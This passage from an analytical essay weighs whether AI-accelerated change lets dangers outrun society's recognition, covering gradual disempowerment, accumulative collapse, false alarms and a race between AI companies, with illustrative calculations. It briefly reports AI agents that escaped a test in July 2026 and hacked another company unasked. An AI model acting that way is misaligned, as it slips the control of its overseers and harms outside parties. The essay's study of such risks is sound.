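3. As technology speeds up, recognition falls further behind.
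4. Nothing else makes up for the delay.

If all four are true, faster technological change raises existential risk.

Each of them is open to dispute. Many technologies can do enormous damage, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that severe disruption is not the same as extinction, a permanent loss of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite research that considers a permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

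People can also escape dangers they never recognised. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. Both would help against an unforeseen disease. They also point out that richer societies seem to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, so fast progress could lower some risks while raising others.

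Most of the evidence that recognition is falling behind comes from studies of how up to date people's beliefs about AI are. It documents delays in science and government, but not a missed danger on this scale.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why small changes in recognition could matter. Suppose new technologies bring ten dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe unless people avert it. If people recognise a share r of the dangers and avert a share a of those they recognise, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

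1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − r × a))¹⁰.

If people avert every danger they recognise, a equals 1. When recognition then falls from 95% to 80%, the total risk rises from 2.5% to 9.6%, because people miss four times as many dangers.

### Missing a danger

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while that of AI systems grows about 25-fold. If the two were equal today, their total would be 13 times as large a year later. Because many experiments can't be rushed, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up by less than research effort does, but still about tenfold.

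To illustrate that pace, they imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed and institutions would keep their usual schedules while events sped up, as if everyone were awake for only 100 minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

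If technology changed ten times as fast, the 22 years that rich countries took to stop making CFCs would bring as much change as 220 years do now.

Nobody has observed a speed-up like this. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly a doubling, and it covers only that company's AI models, not technology in general. AI has solved famous open problems since MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, but mainly in fields such as mathematics, where they expected the fastest progress because researchers don't have to wait for slow experiments. Progress in drugs and power plants is a better test of whether the whole economy will speed up too.

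### Losing the ability to correct course

People may also see a problem but no longer be able to fix it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one version of this in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". In their account, AI becomes better than people at one job after another, and people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without AI ever seizing power. Governments have reason to listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that reason weakens if AI does the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the political end point of their scenario as a state that works efficiently but leaves no room for democratic participation.

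Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. A company may get better decisions by handing them to AI, and its competitors then have to do the same. Each step looks sensible, but nobody is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

Poor collective reasoning could make gradual disempowerment harder to notice. But people could also understand exactly what was happening and no longer have the power to change it, so better information would help only if it came early enough.

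*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a different slow route. Its "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could wear down society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, a divided and distrustful public makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

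Harms that look modest one at a time can add up in this way because a society usually has several lines of defence. Suppose five essential systems, such as power, banking and health care, each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a crisis. All five would then fail together in about one in 300 million crises. If many small problems raise each chance to 20%, that becomes about one in 3,000. Real systems depend on each other, which makes joint failure more likely than this in both cases.

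Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that became global. The example shows how far damage can spread, but not that it would be permanent. By 2021 the world economy was larger than it had been before the pandemic.

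Yang and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They suggest that a decline in collective reasoning could erode society's capacity to deal with all kinds of risks, not only those from AI. The decline would then be a risk factor rather than a cause of catastrophe, and their claim does not depend on any particular account of how a catastrophe would happen.

Evidence for any of these slow routes is thin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their experiments on AI assistance as a first contribution. But the experiments found somewhat lower scores on a short mathematics test, which is far less severe than a society losing the ability to govern itself.

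### Acting on a false alarm

A society can also do something reckless because of a danger that does not exist. American scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. That fear was reasonable when the work began, but by the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds.

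MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future case in which a leading military power expects its rivals to develop a highly effective missile defence. The leading power may feel pressure to strike first, before it loses its advantage. The pressure is just as strong if the expectation is false, and faster change leaves less time to discover the mistake.

Efforts to recognise more dangers can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the society in the earlier example sounds the alarm more readily. It now recognises 95% of the ten dangers instead of 80%, but it also has 20 false alarms, each with a 0.4% chance of provoking a catastrophic reaction. The total risk rises slightly, from 9.6% to 10.0%. How people respond to an alarm matters as much as how often they are right, because delaying a product over a false alarm costs money, while launching a first strike can start a nuclear war.

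### Better reasoning or collapse?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's effect on collective reasoning will "likely be positive overall", because AI could check facts and arguments, forecast better than people, and give good advice on policy. They also expect competition to favour honest AI models, since users prefer them. But they worry that persuasive AI could spread falsehoods, and that people might protect themselves from persuasion by ignoring good arguments as well as bad ones. They suggest the biggest danger may be that society fails to take important new ideas seriously.

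An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this is too optimistic and warned of an "epistemic collapse", in which people no longer share any way of deciding what is true. It argued that the proposed tools work only while people still share one. Users of Community Notes, for example, disagree about facts but mostly agree about what counts as evidence. An AI forecaster can earn trust through a good record, but building that record takes time that people may not have. People might also prefer a chatbot that comforts them to one that tells them the truth.

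Moorhouse answered that people can hold wildly wrong beliefs and still function, because they are mostly right about things that affect their own lives. Someone who is wrong about the age of the Earth still knows which side of the road to drive on. People already defer to others on most questions, and anyone willing to make the effort can check a source's reasoning and warn others if it is bad.

This is a good reason to doubt a general collapse. It is less reassuring about existential risks, because people can be wrong about them, as they can about the age of the Earth, without suffering for it in daily life. A voter who is wrong about the dangers of AI isn't harmed by the mistake until a catastrophe harms everyone.

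Competition may also encourage honesty less than MacAskill and Moorhouse hope. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful. Users can choose honest models only if they can tell which ones are honest, and participants in the persuasion trials were poor at noticing false claims.

Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, has since argued that feedback loops could easily push collective reasoning towards much better or much worse outcomes. If so, asking whether the effect will be positive on average is not very informative.

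The risk also depends on whether AI harms collective reasoning before it improves it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that AI may be able to disrupt collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is normally 0.1% a year, which adds up to 5.4% over 55 years. If AI worsens reasoning and raises the chance to 2% a year for five years, then improves reasoning and lowers it to 0.05% for the next fifty, the total is 11.8%. The risk more than doubles even though society reasons better than before in 50 of the 55 years. An optimist about the long run and a pessimist about the next few years could therefore both be right.

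### When people know and carry on

One objection is that people may recognise the dangers and still fail to prevent them. Grey and Segerie list this among the conditions that make every AI risk worse, noting that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. The example of the ten dangers shows how much this objection matters, and the table gives the total risk.

| Dangers recognised | People avert all recognised dangers | People avert half of them |
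|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% | 22% |

If people act on only half of the dangers they recognise, recognising 80% of dangers instead of 95% raises the risk by just three percentage points, from 23% to 26%. Even perfect recognition would leave it at 22%. Averting all the recognised dangers would reduce the risk far more, even if a fifth of dangers went unnoticed. Under these conditions, inspections and treaties would be a better investment than forecasts.

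The AI companies seem to fit this description. In an Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

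Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By his account, companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear that "less responsible" competitors would get ahead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example of how little one company can achieve by refusing. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over military uses of AI, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

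But whether companies can cooperate depends partly on what they believe. Suppose two companies each decide whether to continue or pause. Continuing has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in which both companies would lose 100, whichever one causes it. The table shows what one company can expect, again with invented numbers.

| | The other continues | The other pauses |
|---|---|---|
| This company continues | 5 − 100p | 10 − 100p |
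| This company pauses | 0 − 100p | 4 |

If p is between 1% and 6%, both companies would be better off if both paused, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Accurate beliefs do not solve this problem, though a rule that binds both companies would. If p is above 6%, a company that expects the other to pause does best by pausing too, so it needs to know what the other believes. If one company puts p at 10% and the other at 3%, the second will continue and the first does better to continue too, so a factual disagreement is enough to keep both in the race.

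The table leaves out the harm to people outside the companies, which is the usual argument for regulation. Governments could make all companies pause at once. But officials and the public have seen much less of the evidence than the worried employees have, and the employees' knowledge helps little if it stays with people who cannot change the rules companies compete under.

Companies also sometimes slow down without such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. That same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies may have had different incentives, or may have judged the danger differently.

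Better recognition could therefore lead to more action. Suppose people who recognise 80% of the dangers avert half of those they recognise. If they recognised 95%, wider agreement would let them avert 70% of those. The total risk would then fall from 26% to about 16%, a larger drop than in the version where people avert everything they recognise. Nobody has measured how strongly recognition affects action. If the effect is weak, the objection from cooperation defeats most of the argument. The employees' fears also don't prove that there is a danger, since people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

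### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Such a technology can transform society, but it takes decades, and people keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and safety limits. On this view, people have time to recognize problems, and catastrophes caused by AI escaping human control are a speculative concern.

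Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means limiting harm and helping society recover from it, whatever its source. They are wary of drastic restrictions that assume AI is about to become uncontrollable, because such restrictions could do harm if the assumption is wrong. This is a version of the worry about false alarms.

Some technologies can be dangerous before they spread. Nuclear weapons changed the world when only one country had them, and a single laboratory could release an engineered disease. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 mattered before any outside organisation had adopted the AI models that found them.

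However, that case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because having replacement standards ready is what they mean by resilience. Their position is strongest for harms that require millions of users, such as job losses, and weakest for harms that a single user can cause.

A normal technology can also overwhelm institutions. CFCs were an ordinary industrial product that spread over decades, yet they damaged the ozone layer before governments agreed to limit them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard slow social harms, including the erosion of trust and the spread of unreliable information, as more important than AI takeover scenarios. They share many of Kasirzadeh's worries, and disagree with her mainly about whether these problems could end in a collapse without recovery.

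### AI as a social technology

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Alison Gopnik and James Evans compared large AI models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use knowledge that others have produced. A price, for example, sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a chatbot does something similar with text. Farrell and Shalizi reject the picture of AI as a superior mind.

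Farrell and Shalizi had earlier written that long before AI, people lived with vast, impersonal systems that nobody fully understood. Markets and bureaucracies can produce cruel or stupid results, but societies have learned to limit the damage with laws, elections and professional standards. On this view, another such system would be a familiar kind of political problem, and the questions would be who gains power and whose knowledge is lost when the system summarizes it.

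This is a serious objection to stories in which one machine outwits humanity, but a much weaker objection to the claim that recognition is falling behind. If AI is a new part of how society thinks, a fault in it could make every other danger harder to recognise. Societies also adapted slowly to earlier social technologies. Printing reached Europe in the 1450s, but the first scientific journals did not appear until 1665. People had two centuries to develop new ways of checking printed claims, and no technology that existed then could have ended civilisation.

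The comparison also fits some AI systems better than others. A chatbot that answers from its training data resembles a library or a price. The comparison is weaker for the agents that escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do. A system can be both a social technology and an agent, just as a bureaucracy both stores knowledge and acts on it.

### Do people sleepwalk into disaster?

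People usually notice a growing danger and respond to it, but forecasters of disaster often assume that everyone else will carry on as before. The researcher Stefan Schubert named this error "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. Karl Marx, for example, expected a revolution but did not expect governments to reduce the pressure for one with reforms. Predictions of disaster can also help prevent it. Programmers repaired the Year 2000 bug, which could have crashed many computers, largely because others had predicted chaos.

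Jedlička makes a similar criticism of gradual disempowerment and of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. In both scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, whereas real people form movements, go on strike, vote and change their minds. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and claims that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as the damage builds up. But neither scenario includes a detailed explanation of why organised resistance would fail.

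Schubert's point weakens the premise that recognition is falling behind but supports the premise that it is necessary. People avoided the disasters in his examples because someone saw them coming and others took the warning seriously. Anyone who relaxes on the assumption that people always respond to danger in time makes such a response slightly less likely.

The examples may also be unusually easy. People knew the exact date of the Year 2000 problem in advance, and a missed bug would have crashed a computer rather than ended civilisation. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a perfect record so far is weaker evidence than it looks.

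Strong reactions can also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. Such a break could come before the AI itself. People who believe that a rival country, company or class is about to gain permanent power may act rashly to prevent it, even if they are mistaken.

### A few experts, or AI advisers

Most people do not need to understand a danger if a few experts understand it and decision-makers listen to them. A few chemists were enough to start the response to CFCs, and about 30 people at a handful of companies and agencies may be enough to deal with a flaw in cryptography.

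Decision-makers also have to believe the experts, though. Suppose experts have a 99% chance of recognising each of the ten dangers, and governments accept their warnings 80% of the time. Governments then have only a 79% chance of recognising each danger, and the total risk is about 10% even if they avert every danger they recognise. Governments could easily learn to pick better advisers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that they often choose people for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. On AI, well-informed people also disagree widely about the chance of extinction, so a government can find a respectable expert to support almost any policy.

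AI advisers could be faster and better informed than human ones. If developers succeed in making very capable AI that does what people want, it might solve most of the remaining problems, which would make preparing for them now a waste of effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. It makes little sense, for example, to search by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

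They give several reasons why relying on AI advisers does not work for everything. Some dangers will arrive before the advisers do. A small group might use a less capable AI to seize power, and would then control the better AI that comes later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some are possible only while nobody knows who will get ahead. The United States and China could agree now that whichever country gets ahead will share the benefits, but that country would have little reason to sign afterwards. Procurement or privacy rules may also prevent officials from using the best AI, or officials may ignore advice they dislike.

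Relying on AI advisers could also weaken the people they advise. Marchal and colleagues worry that an AI agent that solves problems before its user has put them into words could dull curiosity, which they describe as the ability to notice a gap in one's own knowledge. A personalised agent might also keep its user away from unfamiliar views. A minister who has lost the habit of asking questions would be slow to notice that an adviser had missed something.

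Imperfect AI advisers could still improve the odds considerably, especially if governments keep several independent ones and test them on questions with known answers. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so buying several products may not be enough to get independent advice. The advisers would also have to be in use before the first serious danger appears, and officials would need enough experience with them to know when to overrule them.
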